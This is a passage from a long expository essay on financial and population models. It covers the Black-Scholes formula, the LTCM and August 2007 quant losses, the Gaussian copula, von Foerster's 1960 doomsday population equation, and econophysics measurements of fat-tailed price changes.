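which is the equation for heat spreading along a rod. The option's payoff at expiry plays the part of the initial temperature. Physicists had known how to solve this equation since the early nineteenth century, but Black had spent little time on differential equations and got stuck. He and Scholes eventually took Sprenkle's formula, set both the growth rate and the discount rate to r, and checked that the result satisfied their equation. For a call with strike K and time T to expiry it is

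$$C = S\,N(d_1) - K e^{-rT} N(d_2), \qquad d_1 = \frac{\ln(S/K) + (r + \sigma^2/2)T}{\sigma\sqrt{T}}, \qquad d_2 = d_1 - \sigma\sqrt{T}$$

where N(d) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below d. For the $100 share above, with r at 5%, d₁ is 0.35 and d₂ is 0.15. The call costs 100 × 0.637 − 95.12 × 0.560, or about $10.45, and the hedge is 0.64 of a share. If volatility is 30%, the price rises to $14.23. Volatility is the only input that a trader has to estimate.

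The derivation rests on these assumptions:

- The share price follows a random walk in logarithms, without jumps and with constant volatility.
- The riskless rate is known and constant.
- The share pays no dividend, and the owner can use the option only at expiry.
- Trading costs nothing.
- Anyone can borrow any part of a security's price at the riskless rate.
- Short sellers face no penalties.
- Traders adjust the hedge continuously (Merton's addition).

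Black never fully accepted the assumption of continuous adjustment, since even tiny trading costs make it impossible, and he preferred his original derivation of the formula from the Capital Asset Pricing Model. Several of the other assumptions were also very unrealistic in 1973. Commissions were high, American rules barred investors from borrowing the full price of shares, and people who lent shares to short sellers kept the proceeds of the sale.

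### Chicago prices and the volatility smile

A trader can use the formula in reverse to calculate an option's implied volatility, which is the volatility that would produce the option's market price. Under the formula, all options on one share with the same expiry date should have the same implied volatility, whatever their strikes, because the share has only one volatility.

Black and Scholes found that their formula only approximately fit prices in the small New York options market. Dan Galai, a doctoral student of Scholes, found a worse fit on the Chicago Board Options Exchange, which opened in 1973. MacKenzie reports that by the second half of the 1970s, the discrepancies in Chicago had become too small to matter economically. By then, Black was selling sheets of theoretical prices, which traders used to find options that were expensive or cheap relative to others on the same share. They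 sold the expensive ones and bought the cheap ones, which pushed prices toward the formula's values.

In *Constructing a market, performing theory* (2003), MacKenzie and Yuval Millo argue that the theory succeeded because markets changed to fit it. Economists use the term reflexivity when a model or forecast changes the outcome it describes. Besides the price sheets, MacKenzie cites the exchange's lawyer, who recalled that the formula made regulators stop thinking of options as gambling. Regulators also let market makers buy shares entirely with borrowed money if their holdings stayed close to the hedge that the formula prescribed, which made one of the formula's assumptions true for those market makers.

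The American stock market crashed on 19 October 1987. If prices followed the random walk in the model, that day's fall in S&P index futures would have had a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶⁰. Since then, implied volatility has varied with the strike price, a pattern traders call the volatility smile or skew, and has been highest for options that pay off in a crash. Under the formula, raising volatility from 20% to 30% increases the price of a three-month put with a strike of $80 on a $100 share from about 3 cents to 33 cents.

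Some of the evidence counts against MacKenzie. Mixon (2009) concludes that the model refined what option traders were already doing, and that the new exchange contributed more than the model to the boom in trading. Healy (2006), in *MacKenzie's Engine*, notes that every economic theory is "performed" in the trivial sense that people carry out economic life. He adds that MacKenzie calls crude the claim that any formula would have worked if authoritative people had proposed it. MacKenzie seems right about this, because a trader who follows an arbitrary formula will lose money to one who hedges properly.

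The physicist Jean-Philippe Bouchaud writes in *Mandelbrot, Financial Markets and the Origins of "Econophysics"* (2026) that volatility smiles are already visible in Bachelier's data from 1900. If so, the unusual period was the decade or so before the crash, when implied volatilities were nearly equal across strike prices, and this supports MacKenzie. Traders who were slowly learning the correct price would not have unlearned it in 1987. Widespread use of the formula could lower trading costs and loosen the rules on borrowing, but it could not stop share prices from jumping.

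### Long-Term Capital Management and August 2007

Merton and Scholes were partners in Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that bought bonds it considered cheap, sold similar ones it considered expensive, and waited for the prices to converge. The price gaps were tiny, so the fund borrowed heavily. It began 1998 with about $4.7 billion of capital and about $125 billion of debt, so a fall of less than 4% in the value of its assets would wipe out its capital.

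On 17 August 1998 Russia defaulted on government bonds, and investors everywhere rushed into the safest ones. Long-Term Capital Management had bet that the price gaps between safe and riskier bonds would narrow, but they widened. Lenders demanded more collateral, and funds had to sell, which widened the gaps further. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, record that the fund lost $550 million on 21 August alone. By late September it had lost over $4 billion, and a group of banks took it over for about $3.6 billion.

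The fund's models didn't account for other funds and banks holding the same trades. Two bonds may have little in common except their owners, and that connection doesn't show up in past prices if the owners have never had to sell at the same time. The banks that took over the fund got their money back with a small profit, which suggests that many of the trades were sound for an investor who could wait. The fund couldn't wait because of its leverage. The option formula, which people often blame for the collapse, has no bearing on how much a fund should borrow.

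The losses of August 2007 make it easier to separate the effects of the model from those of leverage. In the week of 6 August, funds that chose shares by computer lost enormous sums, while the wider market hardly moved for the first two days. Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer said the bank had seen 25-standard-deviation moves several days in a row. On a bell curve, the probability of one such day is less than 1 in 10¹³⁷, so the estimated standard deviation was obviously wrong.

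Khandani and Lo could not see the funds' positions, so they simulated a simple strategy that each day buys the American shares that did worst the day before and sells short those that did best. Its average return fell from 0.57% a day in 1998 to 0.13% in 2007 as more investors competed for the same opportunities. To match its 1998 return in 2007, a fund using the strategy would have had to raise its total positions from twice its capital to almost nine times. Khandani and Lo assumed positions of eight times capital in their simulation of August 2007.

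| August 2007 | Without borrowing | With positions of eight times capital |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7th | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8th | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9th | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10th | +5.92% | +23.67% |
| Whole week | −0.43% | −1.72% |

(The weekly figures add up the daily returns, including Monday's gain.) A fund that kept its positions lost very little, while one that cut them on Thursday evening had lost more than a quarter of its capital and missed the rebound.

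Khandani and Lo think the most likely cause is that one or more large funds sold their holdings quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgages, and hurt everyone with similar holdings. They illustrate this with a fund that buys shares with odd identification numbers and sells those with even ones. Even this meaningless strategy would lose money if a large fund that followed it had to sell. They stress that their evidence is indirect, but the Friday rebound fits their explanation well. In a follow-up, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2011), they traced a first wave of selling to 45 minutes on the morning of 1 August.

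The models wrongly treated risk as something outside the funds, when much of it came from the number of funds using similar models. Incentives made this worse, because investors expected the old returns and a manager who borrowed less than her rivals would have looked less successful than them until that week.

### The Gaussian copula

Banks in the 2000s pooled thousands of mortgages and mortgage bonds and cut the pools into slices. Defaults hit the bottom slice first, so the top slice loses money only if very many loans fail together, and its value depends mainly on how closely defaults are linked. The usual tool for this was the Gaussian copula, which the statistician David Li applied to credit in 2000. It gives each loan i a score

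$$X_i = \sqrt{\rho}\,M + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,Z_i$$

where M is a bell-curve variable common to all loans, Zᵢ is one that belongs to that loan alone, and ρ is the correlation between scores. A loan defaults if its score falls below a threshold that matches its chance of default.

Suppose each loan in a very large pool has a 5% chance of default, and the top slice loses money only if more than 20% of the loans default. The chance of a loss is about one in 9,000 if ρ is 0.05, but about one in 23 if ρ is 0.3. The result is also very sensitive to errors in the default rate. If that rate is 10%, the chance of a loss rises to one in 50 even with ρ at 0.05. Modelers had to estimate ρ and the default rate largely from years in which American house prices rose almost everywhere.

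The copula left out the effect of a national fall in house prices. When prices fell, borrowers who had counted on refinancing couldn't, and foreclosures pushed nearby prices down further. Defaults therefore became most closely linked when they were most common, whereas in the copula the link between any two loans fades in the extremes. Lenders had also begun lending to riskier people because they could sell the loans, so old default rates no longer applied. The economist Robert Lucas had warned about this kind of change in 1976. The official American inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that received Moody's top rating in 2006 later lost it.

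The model deserves more blame here than in 1998 or 2007, because these slices were bad investments even for an owner with no debt. But incentives were also to blame, because nobody in the chain gained much by asking for a higher ρ. Lenders passed the risk on, and the banks that sold the slices paid the agencies that rated them.

### What Renaissance Technologies can show

The strongest case for outsiders in finance is Renaissance Technologies, which the mathematician Jim Simons founded in 1982 and staffed with mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists. In his 2019 history of the firm, the journalist Gregory Zuckerman puts the average return of its Medallion fund from 1988 to 2018 at 66% a year before fees and 39% after. Khandani and Lo write that, more generally, computer scientists, mathematicians and engineers founded the most successful of the funds that trade many shares by computer.

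Luck can't plausibly explain thirty years of such returns. They show that people without a background in finance can find patterns that professionals have missed. But Medallion makes a huge number of short-lived trades, so it can profit from very weak patterns. Someone who wins 51% of even bets has about a 98% chance of being ahead after 10,000 of them, even if she doesn't know why she wins. Each day's trading also tests the fund's models on new data, so bad ones don't last long. Forecasters of epidemics or financial crises get far less feedback.

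The firm keeps its methods secret, so the returns don't show which skills mattered. They also don't show how the average physicist does on Wall Street. Even the firm's other funds haven't reliably matched them. In 2020 its largest fund for outside investors, which holds shares for longer, lost about a fifth of its value while Medallion gained about three quarters. Renaissance also lost money in August 2007, when one of its main funds fell 8.7% in the first days of the month.

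### The modelers' manifesto

In January 2009 Emanuel Derman, who had moved into finance from particle physics, and Paul Wilmott, who had moved from applied mathematics, published *The Financial Modelers' Manifesto* in response to the crisis. Derman and Wilmott (2009) argue that finance has no fundamental laws and no repeatable experiments, and that models do not stay right because "the world changes in response to the ones we use". They ridicule the mortgage models for reducing all uncertainty to a single correlation.

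They nevertheless defend Black-Scholes as "a model for models". It gives a recipe for making an option out of shares and loans, so the option should cost what its ingredients cost. They compare this to pricing canned fruit salad by adding up the costs of ingredients, wages and delivery. I think this is a good defense. A trader who follows the recipe with the wrong volatility loses money on the hedge and finds out within days. The buyer of a top mortgage slice had no such recipe and could wait years to learn that the correlation, ρ, was wrong.

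The manifesto ends with an oath in which modelers promise to state their assumptions and not to give users "false comfort" about a model's accuracy. Keeping that promise would have helped with the copula, but it would have helped less with the funds of 1998 and 2007, which were in danger because they had borrowed so much and so many others had made the same trades.

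## 1960 to 2026: the equation that predicted an infinite human population

A forecast of world population can be wrong and still look good for thirty years, whereas a trader who hedges an option with the wrong volatility finds out within days. In November 1960, *Science* published a paper by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot predicting that the human population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. All three worked in the department of electrical engineering at the University of Illinois and were outsiders to demography. Von Foerster was an Austrian physicist and a leader in cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves, and Mora and Amiot were his students.

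### Hyperbolic growth

If each person adds to the population at a constant rate, the population grows exponentially and always takes the same time to double. Biologists usually assume that crowding lowers the rate, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, argued that humans might be different because they communicate. They pictured humanity as a coalition playing a game against nature, and a larger coalition may play better. So they let the growth rate rise with the population N, in proportion to $N^{1/k}$:

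$$\frac{dN}{dt} = a_0 N^{1 + 1/k}$$

Dividing both sides by the power of N and integrating gives

$$N^{-1/k} = \frac{a_0}{k}\,(t_0 - t)$$

The left side falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the date t₀. But $N^{-1/k}$ can only be zero if N is infinite. Solving for N,

$$N = \frac{K}{(t_0 - t)^k}, \qquad K = \left(\frac{k}{a_0}\right)^k$$

This is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with size. The formula reaches infinity at a finite date, which exponential growth never does, however fast it is. If k is 1, the population doubles each time half the remaining time passes. With 100 years left, it doubles in 50 years, then in 25, then in 12.5, so infinitely many doublings fit into the century.

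Von Foerster and his students collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ almost to 1958, and fitted the formula's three constants to them. They got t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.50, K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹ and k = 0.990 ± 0.009, and the estimates typically lay about 7% from the curve. Since k is almost 1, the yearly increase is roughly proportional to the square of the population. The physicist Fowler later based a theory on this relationship in *Binary Population Growth Processes* (1983). Von Foerster and his students also ran the formula backward for fun and found that it gave a population of one person about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

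The estimates lie close to a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, but the horizontal scale is the time left until t₀, and von Foerster and his colleagues chose t₀ to make the line as straight as possible. The error of 5.5 years only measures how far the estimates scatter around the curve if the formula is right. *A world population growth model* (2014) shows how much uncertainty that error leaves out. In it, Rein Taagepera, a political scientist who trained as a physicist, used estimates from the year 400 to 1900 and got a k of 0.70 and an infinite population in 1980. His curve gives 4.2 billion people for 1960, when there were about 3 billion. By this fit, the world's population had fallen below the hyperbola before von Foerster published it, and including the more recent data had only made the predicted date later.

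### The demographers' objections

Mathematicians and demographers attacked the paper in the letters pages of *Science*. Ansley Coale of Princeton, a leading demographer of the time, objected in a June 1961 letter headed "Population Density and Growth", and the authors published a reply several times as long.

The equation's central assumption was that more people make for faster growth. Demographers instead attributed the twentieth century's acceleration to medicine and sanitation, which had cut death rates while birth rates stayed high. But even if nobody died, a population could grow no faster than its birth rate, which in 1960 was about 35 per 1,000 people a year, or 3.5%. The formula's growth rate, k/(t₀ − t), passes 3.5% in 1998. The data available in 1960 were enough to show that, for the formula to hold after that, women would have to start having more children than they did in 1960,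 and soon more than is biologically possible.

Von Foerster and his coauthors defended the paper again in 1962, in a reply titled "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". A projection states what will happen if certain assumptions hold, while a forecast also asserts that they will. The subtitle of the 1960 paper was a projection, since it said that the population would approach infinity if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. The historian Alan MacEachern, who went through von Foerster's papers for *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (2026), found that he had written a withering rebuttal to one letter before *Science* told him it was a joke.

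### Thirty good years

The equation then predicted the population rather well. In the table, the actual figures up to 2010 are averages of modern estimates that Taagepera compiled, and the 2020 figure is from the United Nations.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Error of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | −8% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | −11% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | −11% |
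| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | −5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.0 | +14% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.9 | +59% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | +240% |

For three decades, there were more people than the formula predicted. Stuart Umpleby, himself a cybernetician, lists two checks that *Science* published during this time in his *Papers on World Population*: James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and his own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). Umpleby's title was right, as the world had just reached 5 billion people and the formula gave 4.7 billion. In 1990 he argued that the dispute looked like one of Thomas Kuhn's scientific revolutions, with demographers assuming stability and natural scientists observing instability.

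By then the theory's central claim, that population growth speeds up, had already failed. In the 1970s the population grew by 1.9% a year, as the formula implied. In the 1980s it grew by 1.7% a year instead of the implied 2.4%, and in the 1990s by 1.3% instead of 3.2%. The total still looked consistent with the formula in 1990 because the population had started above the curve and took time to fall below it. Comparing growth rates instead of totals would have revealed the problem about ten years earlier.

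The equation's good years are also weak evidence for it, because assuming a constant growth rate gave better predictions. On modern estimates, the population grew by about 1.85% a year in the 1950s. Extending that rate from 1960 gives 5.26 billion people for 1990, when the actual number was 5.28 billion. The same forecast is 5% too high for 2000 and about 17% too high for 2020. Exponential and hyperbolic growth are hard to tell apart until the hyperbola gets close to the date when it reaches infinity, so thirty years of successful predictions did not test whether growth was hyperbolic rather than exponential.

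The equation beat most demographers' projections through the 1970s and 1980s, according to bdnews24's *1960 Science paper predicted human population doomsday on Nov 13, 2026* (2026), which draws on a report in The Independent. This is plausible for the older projections. In 1951 the United Nations expected at most about 3.6 billion people in 1980, largely because its demographers did not foresee how fast death rates would fall. The equation's 4.0 billion was closer to the truth. The demographer Keyfitz had compared 1,000 population forecasts with what happened, and in *Can Knowledge Improve Forecasts?* (1982) he saw "ample room for improvement".

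But the fairest comparison is with what specialists were predicting at the time. The United Nations' middle projection, published in 1958, was closer than the formula for both 1975 and 2000. It gave 3.8 billion people for 1975 and 6.3 billion for 2000, while the formula gave 3.6 and 6.9 billion. The actual numbers were about 4.1 and 6.0 billion.

### Fertility by choice

The growth rate of the world's population peaked in the 1960s, just after the paper came out (Shendruk, 2026, *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*). The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*) that the prediction failed because von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children, which is the usual explanation.

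Demographers had described this mechanism well before 1960. As countries get richer, death rates fall first and birth rates follow some decades later, so the population grows very fast in between. Birth rates fall once more children survive, families move to cities, and girls stay in school longer, though scholars still argue about which of these matters most. Much of Europe had already been through this transition. An equation whose only variable is the total number of people can't represent it, because it gives the same growth rate for 3 billion people with high fertility as for 3 billion with low fertility.

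The last part of the 1960 paper does discuss lower fertility, though. It proposes a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold the population steady as a thermostat holds temperature. The yearly birth rate would have to equal one divided by the average lifespan, which in 1960 meant cutting births by about half. The paper mentions heavy taxes on families with more than two children as one suggestion others had made. The birth rate has since fallen by about that much. Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026) puts it at slightly less than half the 1960 rate. The population is still growing by a little under 1% a year, partly because people live longer. With a lifespan of 73 years, the paper's rule requires about 14 births per 1,000 people a year, and there are still about 16 or 17.

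They were wrong about how birth rates would fall. They wrote as if society would have to impose lower fertility, and some governments did use force, above all China and, for a time in the 1970s, India. In most countries, however, birth rates fell because couples wanted smaller families and got the means to have them, a mechanism the equation lacked. Von Foerster heard this argument within weeks from a pregnant woman in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, who already had two teenage daughters. She had read about the paper in TIME and wrote to him that overpopulation "would soon be regulated" if women could have only the children they wanted. MacEachern found her letter in the archive, along with his reply that he agreed wholeheartedly.

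### Forecast or provocation

As the date approached, people disagreed about whether the paper was ever a forecast. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, treats it as one and calls it dead wrong. Cohen told Gibbs that the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The fitted value of 2026.87 does fall in mid-November, but its error was 5.5 years either way, so the date could just as well have been any day from 2021 to 2032.

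Luis Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, goes further in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026). He describes the paper as a tongue-in-cheek way of urging people to act before the planet's limits did it for them. He also argues that past data can't predict a system that adapts and regulates itself. There is good evidence that the paper was tongue-in-cheek. Von Foerster had trained as a stage magician, and in drafts held in his archive he had humanity "choke" to death before he settled on the funnier "squeezed". TIME reported in 1960, in *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.*, that he "does not really believe" the population would become infinite.

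The larger point is harder to find in the paper. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot wrote that Napoleon could have predicted the date to within 30 years, and they had "considerable confidence" that technology would keep pace with population for at least three more generations. They then defended the curve in *Science* for more than a year. They most likely meant the infinity as a joke and the curve seriously. Other people took the curve seriously too, and it appeared in textbooks, before a Canadian parliamentary committee in 1963 and in an abortion case at the US Supreme Court in 1971. Admirers who call the paper a provocation can't also credit it for its accurate forecasts up to 1990.

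### The economists' version and a new date

The idea that more people make for faster growth outlived the forecast. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer derived it from two assumptions that economists could argue about. In his model, output is $A N^{\alpha}$, where A is the level of technology and α is less than 1 because land is fixed, so income per person is $A N^{\alpha - 1}$. The first assumption, from Thomas Malthus, is that the population grows until income per person falls to a subsistence level $\bar{y}$. This gives

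$$N = \left(\frac{A}{\bar{y}}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

so the population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology. The second assumption is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, and that everyone can use it. Technology then grows at a rate gN, where g is a constant, and so

$$\frac{1}{N}\frac{dN}{dt} = \frac{g}{1-\alpha}\,N$$

This is von Foerster's equation with k = 1. It replaces the coalition against nature with a count of inventors.

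Kremer also found a test that did not depend on fitting a curve. When the last ice age ended, rising seas cut the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island off from the Old World. If more people produce more inventions, the larger regions should have pulled ahead, and by 1500 they had. The Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, in that order, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. Five regions are a small sample, and they differed in crops and animals as well as size, but this is better evidence than another fit to the same series. To account for recent history, Kremer assumed that population growth falls once incomes are high enough, so his model produces both the long acceleration and the slowdown, and the population does not become infinite.

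Taagepera modified the hyperbola so that it levels off at about 10.2 billion people. His curve gave 7.6 billion for 2020, about 3% too low. It needs five constants, and he points out that fitting a curve to early growth can give a badly wrong upper limit.

In 2001 the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted hyperbolic curves with added oscillations to world population, economic output and share indexes. Sornette was already using a related formula to forecast stock-market crashes. They found a common singularity, the point where the formula becomes infinite, in 2052, give or take ten years. They knew that population growth had peaked around 1970, and suggested that friction and "finite-size effects", the physicist's term for the way a phase transition blurs in a small sample, were rounding off the singularity. They also suggested that the world had already entered the transition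 to a new regime.

Their case is stronger for economic output than for population, because output does not depend on births alone. David Roodman's 2020 growth model starts from the same long acceleration in output. Their explanation for population is hard to test, because almost any slowdown fits if the transition can begin 80 years before the singularity. They also borrow a term from the physics of magnets for something demographers can observe directly, the number of children women have in each country.

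## Since 1963: what econophysics measured in financial markets

The physicists who turned to finance in the 1990s had far more data than von Foerster and his students, who fitted their curve to 24 estimates of world population. These physicists could get a record of every trade on whole stock exchanges, so they could measure how often extreme price changes happen. Most of the econophysics that has lasted is measurement of this kind. Bouchaud, one of the first physicists in the field, says its initial ambition was to measure before modeling.

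### Mandelbrot's cotton prices

In 1963 Benoit Mandelbrot, a mathematician at IBM, published a study of cotton prices. He had daily prices from two periods and monthly prices going back to 1880, and in all of them large changes were far too common for a bell curve. He proposed that price changes follow a stable law, in which the sum of several independent changes has the same distribution as a single change, apart from its scale. The bell curve is one stable law, and all the others have power-law tails with an exponent below 2 and therefore infinite variance. Mandelbrot estimated an exponent of about 1.7 for cotton.

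A monthly price change is the sum of daily ones, so the same stable law would describe changes over any interval. Typical changes would grow in proportion to the number of days raised to the power 1/α, where α is the tail exponent. With an exponent of 1.7, the price would typically move about six times as far in a month of 21 trading days as in one day, compared with 4.6 times under Bachelier's square-root rule. Economists took the idea seriously, although an infinite variance would have made many of their methods useless. In 1965 Eugene Fama supported the idea with data on the thirty shares in the Dow Jones index.

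The hypothesis wrongly predicted that the distribution keeps its shape as the interval gets longer. Monthly changes in share prices are closer to a bell curve than daily ones. In 1974 Robert Blattberg and Nicholas Gonedes showed that Student's t, a distribution that can have fat tails and a finite variance, described daily changes better than a stable law. By 1976 Fama himself was treating monthly changes as roughly bell-shaped.

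### The inverse cubic law

Physicists at first returned to stable laws. In 1995 Rosario Mantegna and H. Eugene Stanley fitted one with an exponent of 1.4 to short-term changes in the S&P 500 index, though they saw that it did not fit the tails. Three years later Stanley's group at Boston University used much more data in *Inverse Cubic Law for the Distribution of Stock Price Variations*, by Gopikrishnan, Meyer and colleagues. They followed 1,000 companies in a database of every trade on three major American markets in 1994 and 1995, and found a tail exponent of about 3, well above the limit of 2 for stable laws. They checked the result by lengthening the time interval from five minutes to two hours and by analyzing the S&P 500 over 13 years.

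Under this inverse cubic law, the probability of a change larger than x is proportional to 1/x³, so a move of more than 10 standard deviations is 8 times rarer than one of more than 5. Under a bell curve, it is about 4 × 10¹⁶ times rarer. If a share moves by more than 5 standard deviations about once in four years, the cubic law implies a move of more than 10 about once in 32 years. Under a bell curve, a move of more than 5 would happen about once in 7,000 years.

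An exponent of 3 means the variance is finite, so the standard deviation is meaningful. But the average fourth power of the changes is infinite, so estimates of the variance converge much more slowly than textbook formulas predict.

### How to estimate a tail exponent

The obvious method is to plot the share of changes above each size on logarithmic axes and measure the slope. But each point also counts all the larger changes, so neighboring points are correlated. This makes the plot look misleadingly smooth and the usual error bars for a fitted line far too small.

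A straight stretch can also appear without a power law. The logarithm of a lognormal variable follows a bell curve, and the slope on the plot keeps getting steeper. If that bell curve has a standard deviation of 1, the slope goes from 2.4 at the one-in-44 event to 3.3 at the one-in-740 event. With a few thousand observations, a researcher could easily draw a line through that range and report a power law with an exponent of 2.8.

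In 1975 the statistician Bruce Hill published a formula that avoids fitting a line. Put the observations in order from the largest, $X_{(1)}$, downward, and keep the k largest. The estimate is

$$\hat\alpha = \left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{X_{(i)}}{X_{(k+1)}}\right]^{-1}$$

The formula works because, in a power-law tail, the logarithm of the ratio of an observation to the cutoff averages 1/α. Suppose the four largest falls in a share were 8%, 6%, 5% and 4.2%, and the fifth, which serves as the cutoff, was 4%. The four logarithms average 0.34, so the estimate of α is about 2.9. If the largest fall had been 12% instead of 8%, the estimate would be about 2.3.

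Four observations are too few. The standard error is about α divided by the square root of k, so measuring an exponent of 3 to within 0.1 takes about 900 extreme observations, and more if they come in clusters, as large price changes do. But a larger k includes more ordinary changes, which don't follow the power law. In 2009 Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman proposed choosing the cutoff at which the fitted power law comes closest to the data, and then testing whether the fit is good enough and whether other distributions fit equally well. Researchers had previously made many claims of power laws without running those tests.

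Hill's formula also has a weakness, because it relies mostly on the smallest observations, and those don't belong to the tail if the cutoff is too low. Santos and Cajueiro (2024), in *Why you should also use OLS estimation of tail exponents*, prove that the formula is equivalent to fitting a weighted line on the logarithmic plot. With 10,000 observations, the smallest 20% get about 90% of the weight. Santos and Cajueiro therefore recommend also fitting an unweighted line, with a correction for small samples.

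### Re-tests from 2024 to 2026

Recent estimates are mostly near 3, but they depend on the cutoff. For daily changes in the S&P 500 from 2014 to 2024, Santos and Cajueiro got an exponent of about 2.5, which rose to about 3 when they kept only the most extreme days. *Tail Risk Analysis for Financial Time Series* (2024) gives 2.69 for the 50 largest daily losses in the same index and 2.85 for the 500 largest. *Stylized facts in Web3* (2024) reports about 2.63 for hourly changes in crypto token prices.

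Alcalde, Gouet and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the tail index of Pareto-type distributions from geometric records*, used the Dow Jones index from 1985 to 2025. Their method counts days that set a new record for the size of a move and days that came close to the record. With three different definitions of "close", their estimates of the exponent were between 3.1 and 3.3. However, only nine record days were above their threshold, and the widest of the three 95% intervals runs from 2.4 to 4.3. Doubling the size of a move makes it about 5 times rarer if the exponent is 2.4 and about 20 times rarer if it is 4.3.

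The sharpest disagreement comes from physicists. Boor, da Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Power-Law Advantage in the Tails Outweigh the Global q-Gaussian Description?*, compared the power law with the q-Gaussian, a bell curve with an extra parameter that makes its tails fatter. They used data on 21 American stocks, 15 Brazilian stocks and cryptocurrencies. For stock-price changes over one to five minutes, the power law described the tails clearly better. For intervals of about 15 to 25 minutes or longer, the two were generally tied. Boor and colleagues also warn that the usual search for a cutoff will always find some stretch of data that looks like a power law, so it gives a finite exponent even as the whole distribution approaches a bell curve.

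The tie is weaker evidence against the cubic law than it sounds, because a q-Gaussian with fat tails is the same distribution as Student's t, which Blattberg and Gonedes used in 1974, and its tails are power laws. A finite exponent at long intervals may also be correct. Adding up independent changes with an exponent of 3 makes the middle of the distribution more like a bell curve, but the far tail keeps its exponent and only becomes harder to observe.

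Their results still count against a single exponent for all markets. Their fits to the whole distribution imply tail exponents of about 2.6 to 3 for one-minute changes, but about 4 for American shares and about 10 for Brazilian ones over five days. Boor and colleagues' figures imply an exponent of only about 2.1 for changes between the evening close and the next morning's opening. Heckens, Manolakis and colleagues (2024), in *Multivariate Distributions in Non–Stationary Complex Systems II*, found an exponent slightly above 3 in one-second data on 479 American shares, but the tails became extremely heavy when they included overnight changes. An exponent of about 3 describes many markets well over short intervals. The evidence that it is exactly 3, or that it doesn't depend on how a market works, is much weaker.

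The cause is also unsettled. *Towards Realistic and Interpretable Market Simulations* (2025) lists several proposed explanations, including random proportional growth, the sizes of large investors, and herding. According to that paper, nobody had yet measured how much each contributes.

### Who knew about fat tails first

Economists had rejected stable laws before the physicists did, partly with Hill's formula. Dennis Jansen and Casper de Vries applied it to American shares in 1991 and found exponents above 2. In 1994 Mico Loretan and Peter Phillips concluded that share returns have a finite variance but an infinite fourth moment, which puts the exponent between 2 and 4. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) cites a 1996 review by the econometrician Adrian Pagan that reported fat tails with exponents above 2 for both gains and losses.

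Econometricians were also more careful about errors. Stanley's group later reported tail exponents of 3.10 ± 0.03 for gains over five minutes and 2.84 ± 0.12 for losses. Pagan and Phillip Kearns had shown in 1997 that such estimates are less precise than they look, because large price changes cluster together. Mandelbrot had noticed this clustering in 1963, and in 1982 the economist Robert Engle built a usable model of it by letting today's variance depend on recent changes. Engle's model also produces fat tails.

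Economists had mostly worked with daily prices and had used the tail exponent mainly to check whether the variance was finite. Stanley's group used almost 40 million five-minute price changes, from a thousand companies over two years, to ask whether one exponent holds across companies, intervals and countries, and what could explain it if so. The physicists also read some of the older literature. *Economic Fluctuations and Diffusion*, for example, cites economists' work on how price changes depend on trading volume. Mandelbrot deserves the credit for fat tails, economists for the finite variance, and the physicists for showing how widely an exponent near 3 appears.

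### Random matrices and share correlations

An investor who wants to spread risk has to know how each share moves with every other. For 400 shares, that means estimating 79,800 correlations from six years of daily prices, or only about 1,600 observations per share. Many of the measured correlations will be due to chance. Physicists borrowed random matrix theory from nuclear physics to deal with this.

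The method divides the shares into as many uncorrelated portfolios as there are shares. The eigenvalue of each portfolio is its variance, on a scale where a single share has a variance of 1. If N shares were truly independent, every eigenvalue would be 1. But with only T observations of each share, chance alone spreads them between

$$\lambda_{\pm} = \left(1 \pm \sqrt{N/T}\right)^2$$

With 400 shares and 1,600 observations, the limits are 0.25 and 2.25. An investor who chooses the portfolio that looks safest will estimate its variance at 0.25 when the true variance is 1, so its standard deviation is twice what she expects.

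In 1999, Plerou, Gopikrishnan and colleagues applied the theory to the 1,000 largest American shares in *Universal and non-universal properties of cross-correlations in financial time series*. Most eigenvalues agreed with what chance alone would produce, but a few of the largest did not. A longer paper by Plerou, Gopikrishnan and Rosenow, *A Random Matrix Approach to Cross-Correlations in Financial Data*, confirmed this in two more data sets, one covering 422 shares over 35 years. The largest eigenvalue reflects an influence common to all shares. If each pair among 400 shares had a correlation of 0.2, that eigenvalue would be about 81, far above the limit of 2.25. The next largest correspond to industries, as Heckens and colleagues also note. *Random Matrix Theory Analysis of Cross Correlations in Financial Markets* reports good agreement with the theory for Tokyo shares from 1993 to 2001.

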